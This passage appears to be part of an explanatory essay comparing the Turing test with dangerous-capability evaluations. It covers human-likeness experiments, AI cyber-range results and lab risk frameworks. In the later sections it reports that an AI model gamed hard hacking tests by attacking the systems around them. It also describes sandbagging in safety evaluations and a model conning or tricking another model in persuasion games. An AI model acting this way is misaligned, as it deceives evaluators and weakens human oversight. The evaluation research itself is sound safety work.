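Most of the experiments also share the problem that Hayes and Ford pointed out in 1995, which is that a machine passes if researchers find no difference between it and a human. Collecting less evidence therefore makes the test easier to pass.

Suppose an experiment has only ten games and the interrogators correctly identify the machine in eight. Random guessing would do at least that well about 5.5% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. The machine would therefore pass under the rule despite being identified in 80% of its games.

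Jones and Bergen used ELIZA to guard against this problem. The interrogators identified ELIZA as a machine, so the experiment could detect a large difference between a machine and a person, but it might still have missed a moderate one. Llama with a persona won 49 of its 108 games against undergraduates, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 55%. That range is consistent with the students guessing, but also with their being able to find the human in nearly two-thirds of games.

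A better method is to decide beforehand the largest difference from 50% that would count as negligible, then show that the true win rate lies within that margin. For a margin of five percentage points either side, an experimenter needs about 860 games to have an 80% chance of showing this, even if the machine's true win rate is exactly 50%. No machine played more than 254 games in San Diego.

GPT-4.5's result avoids the problem because it was significantly and substantially above chance, so Jones and Bergen didn't have to infer a pass from finding no difference. This pass has the strongest statistical support of those described here. The Finnish result is much weaker because it rests on 36 verdicts and the absence of a difference.

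### Language models as interrogators

Researchers have also tested machines as judges, first on finished conversations. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a group of people read transcripts of Turing tests and decided whether the witness was human. Both the models and the people who only read the transcripts were less accurate than the interrogators who had asked the questions. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) has since turned 557 pairs of conversations from the San Diego games into a standard test for automated judges.

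A judge who works from a transcript can't follow up a suspicious answer, so researchers at Université Paris Cité let the models ask the questions. In *When machines judge humanness*, seven language models, including ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each questioned a hidden participant, either a person or another language model. The models could ask up to ten questions per test, and they asked 1,714 in 238 tests.

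The models acting as interrogators caught a machine three times. In the breakdown given by Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten*, a Hungarian news report on the study, all three were among the 49 tests in which the machine had only a minimal instruction to act human. The interrogators never caught the machine when it had detailed instructions to adopt a believable personality, answer briefly and make the occasional typing error. In the 140 tests with human participants, drawn from 20 volunteers, they correctly identified the human 123 times.

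The second figure makes the models look better than they were, because the interrogators answered "human" in 92% of all tests. They did so in 95 of the 98 tests with machines (97%) and 123 of the 140 with people (88%). They were right in 126 of the 238 tests (53%), fewer than the 140 they would have got right by always answering "human".

Among the interrogators, ChatGPT asked mainly about emotions and relationships, Claude about reasoning, and Mistral surprisingly often about hobbies, but no line of questioning worked. One reason may be that machine and human witnesses had become hard to tell apart even on simple measures. With detailed instructions, the machines' answers averaged 39 words and the people's 38.

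All seven models date from around the first half of 2025, so newer ones may do better. But these models couldn't recognise one another even though they could already write programs and answer difficult questions in many subjects. Skill at judging a Turing test seems to be no better a guide to a model's general ability than skill at passing one.

### Impersonating one particular person

In all these experiments the machine could adopt any persona that seemed human. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) proposes a harder version, the Personal Imitation Game, in which the machine imitates someone the interrogator knows. Two hidden players, the real person and an impersonator, join the interrogator in a chat room for up to ten minutes. All three discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the interrogator then decides which player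 is the real person.

The researchers first had ten groups of three people play among themselves to find out what interrogators rely on. People recognised each other by writing style, personality and facts about each other's lives. The researchers then built a system to imitate one of the paper's authors, combining a language model with a search of ten years of the author's private messages. Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues served as interrogators.

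In ten rounds the system competed with a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and interrogators chose the system in seven. In twenty rounds it competed with the author in person, and interrogators correctly chose the author in thirteen. Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge that neither result differs significantly from chance. If interrogators really can pick out the author 65% of the time, an experiment would need about 85 rounds to have a good chance of showing it. The results suggest that a machine may be able to impersonate a person as well as that person's friends can, but this still needs a proper test.

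The rules also made the machine's task easier. Interrogators couldn't ask personal questions unrelated to the topic, such as what they had given the author for a birthday, because one such question could have exposed the machine immediately. The ban on "trickery or guile" in the first Loebner contest protected its programs similarly. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a separate project, the Individual Turing Test, in which a person's acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely that person was to have written them. Current methods failed to convince acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

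## Human-likeness compared with performance in the same systems

If more human-like systems were also more capable, a Turing test would be an easy way to estimate what a system can do. The experiments with language models can't show whether this is true, because they scored only how human each model seemed. Other researchers have compared human-likeness with performance in the same systems, though usually in tasks much narrower than open conversation.

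### From a photograph to a verdict

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, is the largest study of this kind and was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. The researchers collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems in six tasks, three mainly about language and three mainly about vision. They ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and analysed the same kinds of answers with ten AI judges. In most tests, a judge saw one finished answer and decided whether a person or a machine had produced it. Zhang and colleagues call these tests "Turing-like" because the judge couldn't ask questions.

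In the captioning task, for example, 229 online workers described photographs from a set of 1,000. They had to write at least six words, describe only the important parts of the scene and avoid starting with "There is". The website warned anyone who answered in under four seconds. The workers wrote 2,290 captions, and five programs captioned the same photographs. Each judge saw 40 photographs with one caption each, and people had written about half of the captions. The researchers also included captions that repeated one word, to catch judges who weren't paying attention.

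Judges correctly identified 67% of the human captions and 46% of the machine captions. If half the captions come from machines, the judges' accuracy is the average of the two, 56.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Lower accuracy means a better imitator. The machines weren't quite as convincing as people, since judges took only 54% of the machine captions for human.

The other tasks produced similar results. The last column gives the accuracy of simple computer programs trained to do the judges' job:

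| Task | Human answers recognised | Machine answers recognised | Judges' average | Trained program's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a photograph | 67% | 46% | 56.5% | 77.5% |
| Giving a word associated with another | 58% | 47% | 52.5% | Much higher than people's |
| Conversation, read afterwards | 66% | 47% | 56.5% | 66% |
| Naming a picture's main colour | 55% | 61% | 58% | Lower than people's |
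| Naming three objects in a picture | 53% | 63% | 58% | 81% |
| Moving the eyes over a picture | 63% | 50% | 56.5% | 79.5% |

A score near 50% can mean very little. In the eye-movement task, judges saw a series of points marking where a viewer had looked. As a check, the researchers laid identical gaze patterns over different pictures, and the judges' accuracy was 50%. The judges noticed absurd patterns, such as a gaze fixed on one random spot, 82% of the time. But most people have never had to interpret eye movements, so the judges fooled by a passing program hardly knew what to look for.

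### Nine captioning programs

Zhang and colleagues conclude that how well a system imitated humans barely correlated with conventional measures of AI performance. Their detailed comparison uses the captioning task, which has long had standard scores. They added four more programs for this task, for a total of nine.

One of the scores, BLEU, measures how many of a caption's words and short phrases also appear in captions that people wrote for the same picture. The other, CIDEr, is similar but gives more weight to phrases distinctive to that picture. The program GIT had a higher captioning score than BLIP, but BLIP imitated people better. BLIP and a third program, OFA, were about equally hard to detect, although their captioning scores differed.

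This finding is less firm than the number of tests suggests. Tens of thousands of verdicts can give a quite precise detection rate for each program, but the precision of a correlation between programs depends on how many programs there are. With nine programs, even a measured correlation of zero, on a scale from −1 to 1, would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.66 to 0.66, so the true relationship could be fairly strong in either direction.

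BLEU and CIDEr are also odd measures of performance. Both score a caption by how closely its wording matches captions people wrote, so an accurate caption in unexpected words scores badly. This makes them rough measures of human-likeness, and the study in effect found that two measures of human-likeness gave different results.

An answer can still be human-like without being right, as Turing's wrong sum was. Zhang and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which GPT-4 described a picture accurately but missed part of what made it striking to people.

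A weak correlation can also hide a strong relationship, because the usual coefficient measures only straight-line relationships. Suppose people get 60% of some questions right, and five programs get 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The programs differ from people by 40, 20, 0, 20 and 40 points. Performance completely determines the difference, but the correlation between the two is zero. As the formula for the best possible judge implied, a program can be as easy to detect when it is too good as when it is too bad. If a group of systems includes some on each side of human level, we should expect a weak correlation even if ability strongly affects how human-like they seem.

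### Chess programs that play like people

In chess, where programs overtook the best players long ago, researchers can compare human-likeness with performance above human level. They measure a program's strength by its rating and its human-likeness by the share of positions in which it picks the move a person played.

Reid McIlroy-Young and three colleagues built Maia, a family of chess programs described in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). An ordinary chess engine looks for the move most likely to win, while Maia predicts the move that a person of a certain rating would make, including blunders. The researchers trained nine versions for ratings from about 1100 (a weak casual player) to 1900 (a good club player), each on 12 million online games between players of similar strength.

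Maia matched between 46% and 52% of people's moves, and each version did best at predicting players near the rating it had trained on. The researchers also tested many versions of two very strong engines, Stockfish and Leela, but none matched more than about 46% at any level of human skill. Some of those versions were deliberately weak, such as those that limited Stockfish to looking only a few moves ahead. Making an engine play worse evidently doesn't make it play like a person, because its mistakes are different from a person's.

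At full strength, Stockfish is rated above 3500 on computer chess lists, while the highest official rating any person has reached is 2882. The two scales differ, so the gap is only a rough guide, but no grandmaster would expect to win a match against Stockfish. Maia plays more like a person, but at roughly the level of the club players it copies, so judging the two programs by human-likeness would give the wrong answer about which is stronger.

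The difference in match rates is modest, presumably because many positions have one obvious move that everybody finds. The programs also have different aims, since one was trained to copy human players and the others were built to win. The chess results therefore show that great skill and close resemblance to human play can occur separately, but not how often they do in systems that developers build to be generally useful.

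### Different judges, different rankings

Human-likeness also depends on who is judging. Most of the trained programs in Zhang and colleagues' study were support vector machines, a standard and fairly simple method that learns a boundary between two groups of examples. The program that judged captions received only a numerical summary of each text, without the photograph, but it still recognised 72% of human captions and 83% of machine captions.

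It labeled 83% of machine captions and 28% of human captions as machine-made, a gap of 55 percentage points, compared with only 13 points for human judges. The machine and human captions therefore differed a good deal, but the human judges mostly didn't notice.

The conversation results are the hardest to use for ranking systems by human-likeness, because human judges and the trained program disagreed. Human judges found Blenderbot, an early chatbot from Facebook, the hardest to detect, while the trained program detected it most easily. When Blenderbot talked to another machine, human judges called it human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for conversations between two people. They found ChatGPT-3.5, which could do far more, slightly less convincing. Using the trained program as the judge would have changed the order at the top and any correlation between human-likeness and performance.

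The comparison between people and programs wasn't entirely fair, since the programs learned from thousands of labelled answers. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the programs on the small number of examples that people received in a version with feedback, people did better on captions, the programs did better on word associations, and the two were about equal on conversations. The conversation program did slightly worse than people on a chatbot it hadn't trained on, though it judged single sentences while people read whole conversations.

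Other recent studies suggest that specialised training matters more than being a machine when detecting machine-written text. In *TURING* (2026), two automated detection tools reached 88% accuracy, clearly above the human judges. General-purpose chatbots did worse than people in a German experiment described in Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026). Ten people and six chatbots read short self-descriptions by 70 people and seven chatbots. The people identified the author correctly about 83% of the time and the chatbots 67%. Part of the people's advantage came from the fact that the chatbots' self-descriptions were longer, and the people did worse once the researchers matched the texts for length.

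### When the judges could ask questions

Zhang and colleagues also built a phone app that resembled Turing's game much more closely. Judges put questions to a person and to GPT-3.5 Turbo, then decided which was which after 1, 5, 10 or 20 exchanges, and they were right every time.

There were only ten such conversations, according to the Russian news report *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* (Antipov, 2026). Judges were right in all ten, which is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 69%. That would still be well above the 56.5% for judges who only read conversations, but the freedom to ask questions was not the only difference between the two tests. Judges in the app also compared two witnesses directly and could use the speed and length of the replies as clues.

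Some of the other clues involved ability. GPT-3.5 could be identified because it discussed technical terms from physics and chemistry more easily than most people can. It also struggled to express human values and emotions, and it sometimes refused to answer a question because it was an AI program.

The researchers suspected that these built-in refusals had helped the judges, so they ran 188 more tests with 28 people and a version of Llama 3 70B with its safeguards disabled. The judges now made some mistakes, but they became more accurate as the conversations grew longer. The model was different too, so the experiment doesn't show whether the mistakes came from the new model or the missing safeguards. If the refusals had helped the judges, this is a further sign, after "Human or Not?", that safety training can make a machine easier to identify.

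### Language models in the place of real users

The Conversational Human Authenticity Test (CHAT) measures how well language models imitate particular people on social media. A Russian news report from October 2026, *ИИ всё ещё не умеет убедительно имитировать человеческое общение*, uses that name, and the test's design matches that of an earlier preprint, *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025). The researchers took replies that people had written on X, Bluesky and Reddit, had nine openly available models write replies in those people's place, and then trained a classifier to tell the real replies from the imitations.

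The researchers gave the models a description of the user, then ten of the user's earlier replies as examples of style, then relevant older posts. In the last set-up, they also fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on real users' replies. The classifiers could still identify the source 70 to 80% of the time, according to the news report. The preprint gives 75 to 85% for most of the best imitators in their best set-up.

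The examples of a user's writing and the older posts helped, but the description of the user barely helped and sometimes made the imitation easier to detect. GPT-4.5's win rate, by contrast, doubled when it had a persona. People judged GPT-4.5 after a short chat and relied heavily on manner, whereas a classifier trained on thousands of replies can detect slight differences in word length or emotional tone, which a persona may not change.

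In CHAT's comparisons, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was not clearly more human-like than much smaller models, although larger models in the same family usually do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. This suggests that ability can grow a good deal without making a model more human-like. The evidence is indirect because CHAT measures only resemblance to humans, not what a model knows.

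The other comparison is between base models, which have learned only to continue a text, and instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to carry out requests. The base models were generally more human-like, though much less convenient to use. *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* (2025) points to a likely reason. People in that study compared official instruction-tuned models with versions fine-tuned to sound natural. They preferred the natural versions, and the official models tended to insert disclaimers such as "I am just a language model". Instruction tuning doesn't necessarily add knowledge, but it makes a model's knowledge easier to use, so the more useful version of a model may sound less human.

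CHAT's researchers also had each model write 20 replies to the same message. They then selected the reply closest in meaning to what the real user had written, and separately the reply most likely to pass as human. The two methods chose the same reply 5 to 10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. On Reddit, the median similarity in meaning to the real user's reply (maximum 1) was 0.36 for replies chosen for meaning and 0.19 for those chosen to pass as human.

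Similarity in meaning isn't the same as accuracy, because a person could sensibly answer a message in many ways and the real user chose only one. But the result adds to the evidence from the captions that human-likeness isn't a single quantity, since a reply can have a person's style without the content of what that person would say.

### Narrow programs and general models

Most of the systems that Zhang and colleagues tested could do only one of the six tasks. BLIP can caption a picture but can't play chess or plan a cyberattack, and a program that predicts eye movements can do even less. A weak correlation between human-likeness and performance among such programs may not hold among general models, which can follow an instruction to behave like a person.

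The most versatile systems in Zhang and colleagues' study were among its best imitators. GPT-4o was given all six tasks without any special training, and the judges' average accuracy ranged from 44% to 56%, so they were close to guessing on every task. In the captioning comparison, GPT-4o and two other general models were at least as hard to detect as the specialised programs.

*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) provides contrary evidence. Participants tried to tell human social media discussions from ones generated by language models, and they mistook the generated discussions for human in 39% of cases. Llama 3 70B was more convincing than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o generally did better on standard tests. This compares only two models, so the difference may come from the style each developer preferred.

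Neither result settles how human-likeness and ability are related in the most capable systems of 2026. Many of the systems in Zhang and colleagues' study, including GPT-3 and a word-association program based on Word2Vec, a method from 2013, were old when the journal published it. GPT-4o was more than two years old. A better study would test several dozen recent general models, each with the most effective persona that researchers could find, and compare each model's win rate with its scores on demanding tasks.

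Those tasks would also have to test dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a hospital's network or helping someone make a biological weapon. These studies used captions, chess moves and replies on Reddit, which can't show whether a system has such capabilities. Even a near-perfect correlation in their data would therefore have linked human-likeness only to mostly harmless skills.

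## Evaluations of dangerous capability

AI companies and government institutes test directly whether a system could cause severe harm or help someone else cause it. These dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a system accomplishes, regardless of how human it seems.

### From a harm to a threshold

An evaluation starts from a threat model, which describes a harm and how an AI system could cause it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling the most serious risks, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI closely tracks an area of capability only if it can measure it and sees a plausible path from it to harm on that scale. The company also considers whether the harm would be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools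 of 2021, and whether the damage would be immediate or irreversible.

Testers can't responsibly let a system attack a real power company, so they need safe tasks that stand in for the harm. In cybersecurity, the simplest is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the system has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a larger task, in which the system has to work its way through a simulated network of many computers.

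The testers then try to draw out the system's full ability. They give it software tools and plenty of time, and they often switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. They also let it try more than once. When OpenAI (2025) tested GPT-4.5 for the system card (a safety report that accompanies a new model), it allowed 12 attempts at each challenge and needed only one to succeed. If a model solves a challenge with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once is:

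1 − (1 − p)¹²

If a model gets twelve independent attempts at a task and passes if any of them succeeds, a model that succeeds on 2% of attempts would score about 22%, and one that succeeds on 10% would score about 72%. This is a sensible way to measure danger because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. In the Turing test, a single unconvincing answer can give the machine away, even after eleven convincing ones.

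Finally, the testers compare the results with a threshold. Companies describe their thresholds in words, for example as the ability to help a person with basic training make a known biological weapon. No test score corresponds exactly to such a description, so somebody has to judge whether the evidence is enough. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject.

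### "The Last Ones"

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a cyber range called "The Last Ones". It simulates a company's network and divides an attack into 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that people would need about 20 hours to finish it.

In April 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just announced, ten attempts at the range. It finished three, becoming the first model to complete the range, and averaged 22 steps over all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in its development) had finished six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding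 past earlier projections*.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was better. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this wide would still appear more than a third of the time (p ≈ 0.37). But a small sample matters less here than in a Turing test, because one completed attack is enough to show that a model can complete it. Careless elicitation also makes a model less likely to succeed, whereas careless experimenters make a Turing test easier to pass.

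How much the result shows depends on how realistic the range is. "The Last Ones" had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody had given it access, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

AISI was more cautious about what a failure meant. In April, Mythos Preview couldn't finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the range's ordinary computer systems, so the failure didn't necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. By May, the newer checkpoint had completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts, and the April result was no longer reassuring about industrial systems.

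### A harder network

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI then spent five months building a tougher range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The simulated company had stronger security, and the range's builders hadn't deliberately planted a way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced that the two OpenAI models had taken control of the company's research systems in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts.

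| Range | Model | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

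The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which implies with 95% confidence that its true success rate on this range is at least 74%. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

Some of the conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards against cyberattacks, and the simulated company had automated protection but no security staff. AISI had intended the models to break into the network's external computers first, but a configuration mistake let them reach protected internal systems without doing so. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's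 Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

The mistake weakens the claim that the models could have broken in from outside, but it does much less to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and the two newer models never failed.

### What the thresholds refer to

If seeming human were part of what makes a system dangerous, we might expect the companies' risk thresholds to mention it. OpenAI tracks three areas and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July 2026, has four thresholds. The table gives them in brief, with OpenAI's lower level in each area:

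| Company | Area | What the system must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry | Give people with basic relevant training meaningful help in making a known weapon |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity | Automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would |
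| Anthropic | Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use them |
| Anthropic | New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need |
| Anthropic | Sabotage | Plausibly carry out sabotage, while people rely on it heavily, that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
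| Anthropic | Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress |

None of these thresholds, nor any of OpenAI's Critical ones, refers to whether a model seems human. They mention people only as a standard of skill or as users a system might help. A model that could do the work of Anthropic's entire research staff would meet the last threshold even if every message it wrote was obviously written by a machine.

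OpenAI's framework comes closest to the Turing test where it mentions social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information. The mention appears under "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI is still studying that area and hasn't set High and Critical levels for it. Anthropic's sabotage threshold mentions "subterfuge", but a system can hide what it is doing without hiding that it is a machine.

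The first version of OpenAI's framework had a category for persuasion, with a Critical level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In April 2025, OpenAI removed the category, planning to handle persuasion through rules for how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a problem for society and regulators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's reasons unconvincing and thought that society's share of the responsibility didn't relieve the company of its own. The removal therefore shows how OpenAI defines severe harm, and is poor evidence that persuasion is harmless.

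These texts may change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026.

### The first Critical rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical, the first that OpenAI had placed at that level. The same model, GPT-6 Astra, later solved Zero Energy.

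A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's first evidence came from ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. The company worried that solutions had leaked into the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, the company also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

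OpenAI rated its own product, but it had little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that delayed the release. AISI's later result supports the rating but doesn't fully confirm it, because Zero Energy was a simulation and OpenAI's definition refers to "real-world critical systems".

These tests all measure capability. OpenAI measured propensity separately, by giving models extremely hard hacking tasks that they might be tempted to cheat on by attacking the systems around the test. The company adapted this test from a real intrusion by its agents in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, while Astra, the better hacker, never tried. A model might behave differently outside a test, but the result at least shows that a more capable model isn't always more inclined to misuse its ability.

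### A model that passed

The Turing test had nothing to do with Astra's rating. To find out whether passing is sufficient for danger, we need a system with both a convincing pass and a published risk assessment, and GPT-4.5 has both. With a persona, it beat the real person in 73% of its games. About a month before Jones and Bergen released that result, OpenAI had rated the model in four areas, on a scale that ran from low to critical:

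| Area | Rating | One of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Solved 53% of high-school challenges, 16% of college ones and 2% of professional ones |
| Autonomy | Low | Scored 40% on tasks related to acquiring resources, 38 points below OpenAI's deep research tool |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium | Could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat |
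| Persuasion | Medium | Tricked another model into saying a secret codeword in 72% of games |

The research non-profit METR independently tested GPT-4.5 and estimated its time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, at about 30 minutes. This estimate may be too low, because METR had only a week with an earlier version of the model and used software set up for a different model.

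OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model and performed worse than three of the company's other systems on most of the tests. Its strengths were broad knowledge and natural conversation, and OpenAI's testers found it warm and intuitive. Those qualities presumably helped it pass for human, but they didn't make it good at hacking.

OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 a medium risk rating for weapons, but considered the risk limited because the experts the model could help already had most of the necessary knowledge. Seven weeks later, OpenAI wrote that even without safeguards, its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If that was right, GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test without having a dangerous capability in either area.

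A defender of the test would point to persuasion as the exception. GPT-4.5 had the best results of any OpenAI model in the codeword game, where deep research scored only 24%. In another game, a model played a con artist trying to get money from someone who had just received $100. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of games, again the highest rate, often by asking for only two or three dollars. The victim in both games was another language model, GPT-4o, so the results don't show how well GPT-4.5 would manipulate people. But the model does seem to have been strongest in the area closest to the skill the Turing test measures.

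GPT-4.5 is therefore good evidence that a system can pass the Turing test without being able to carry out a serious cyberattack or operate independently for long. It is weaker evidence that a system can pass and be completely harmless, because the evaluations give only a lower limit on the model's abilities, and because passing for human may itself be a way to cause harm.

The ratings also show a practical problem with using the Turing test as a warning. In the 18 months between GPT-4.5's system card and the announcement about Astra, the highest cyber rating OpenAI had given any model rose to Critical. A Turing test would probably have missed this rise. GPT-4.5 was already judged human more often than real people were, and a newer model winning 80% of its games would be little evidence of skill at hacking.

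### Systems that can't hold a conversation

Only a system that would fail the Turing test however carefully somebody prompted it could disprove the claim that passing is necessary for danger. Astra and Mythos Preview probably don't qualify. Both did very well on cyber tasks without being asked to seem human, but they could probably pass, since the less capable GPT-5 passed in San Diego with a suitable persona. They do show that passing isn't what makes them dangerous, because Zero Energy had no real users for a model to fool.

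Some scientific models meet that condition because they don't produce conversation. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes a model that a company used to design medicines. It normally avoided molecules that were likely to be poisonous. For a security conference, the researchers had it look for poisonous molecules instead. Within six hours it had proposed about 40,000 that met their criteria, including known chemical weapons and many new molecules that it predicted would be at least as toxic.

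This model would fail a Turing test on the first question because it can only answer with a chemical structure. No persona prompt could change that, so the result isn't due to poor elicitation, which is the usual reason for doubting such a failure.

It is less clear how dangerous the results were. Urbina and his colleagues made none of the molecules, so the toxicity was only a prediction. Anyone using the results would have to work out how to make the substance, obtain controlled ingredients and avoid poisoning themselves. The known weapons on the list were already in the scientific literature. The model would be most useful to a skilled chemist with a laboratory, and how much it would add to that chemist's abilities is uncertain.

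Newer tools for biology raise the same issue. A protein design program takes a description of a protein and returns a sequence of amino acids, the units that make up proteins. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used such programs to redesign harmful proteins. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch dangerous requests, and some of that software missed many of the redesigned versions. The software's suppliers then improved it, and it caught most of the versions it had missed. Nobody made the proteins, so the study doesn't show how many would have worked.

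In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used models trained on DNA to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses functioned in the laboratory. The experiment shows that a program can design a working virus without being able to hold a conversation. These viruses can't infect people, and the models' developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data.

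A capability counts as dangerous if it would let *somebody using the system* cause severe harm. These programs can therefore be dangerous even though they do nothing without a human expert, who would pass the Turing test easily. Most weapons also need a person to operate them. A defender of the claim that passing the test is necessary for dangerous capability could still argue that a program that can't take the test hasn't failed it. That would keep the claim technically true but make it less useful, because people who rely on the test for reassurance could conclude nothing about an entire class of tools.

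The design tools are certain to fail the Turing test, but we can't be certain that today's versions would enable severe harm. The cyber models are much closer to being demonstrably dangerous, but they would probably pass. If a design tool could give a skilled group a weapon the group couldn't otherwise make, then a system can be dangerous without passing the test.

### The same weaknesses as the Turing test

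Dangerous-capability evaluations measure something more relevant to danger than the Turing test does, but they also infer what a system can do from a sample of its behaviour. Success is fairly easy to interpret because the system did the task, but failure is as ambiguous as it is in the Turing test. The system may lack the capability, or it may have the capability and not have shown it.

GPT-4.5's biology tests are the clearest example. Before OpenAI added its safeguards, the model scored up to 59% on individual parts of a set of questions about biological threats. With them, it scored 0% on every part because it refused to answer. Someone who saw only the second set of scores might think the model knew nothing about the subject. Similarly, a persona prompt changed GPT-4.5's Turing test result without changing its knowledge.

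Testers can prevent refusals by switching off safeguards, but other limits on measured performance are less obvious and harder to remove. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving up to the largest budget AISI tried, 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and expected further gains beyond that. OpenAI described its results as a lower bound, since better prompts, more training or different tools might have brought out more ability. A finding that a model can't do something therefore nearly always means that a particular team couldn't get the model to do it in the time available.

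A system might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Turing's imagined machine did something similar when it gave a wrong answer to an addition problem. The stakes are higher in a safety evaluation, where a model that can break into a network but deliberately fails to might be rated less dangerous than it is. OpenAI's approach, which depends on someone first suspecting sandbagging, is to find a testing method that overcomes it or, failing that, to assume a cautiously high estimate of the model's real ability.

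The choice of stand-in task matters as much as the effort put into the evaluation. On multiple-choice questions about problems in virology experiments, GPT-4.5 scored 56%, compared with a human average of 40%. When it had to explain in its own words how to fix faulty laboratory procedures, it scored 18%, while the median expert scored 42%. The two tests cover similar skills but lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model is better than a scientist.

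Models have since improved a great deal on such tests. According to AISI, they now do better than experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting. One might infer that a beginner with one of these models could do an expert's work in a laboratory.

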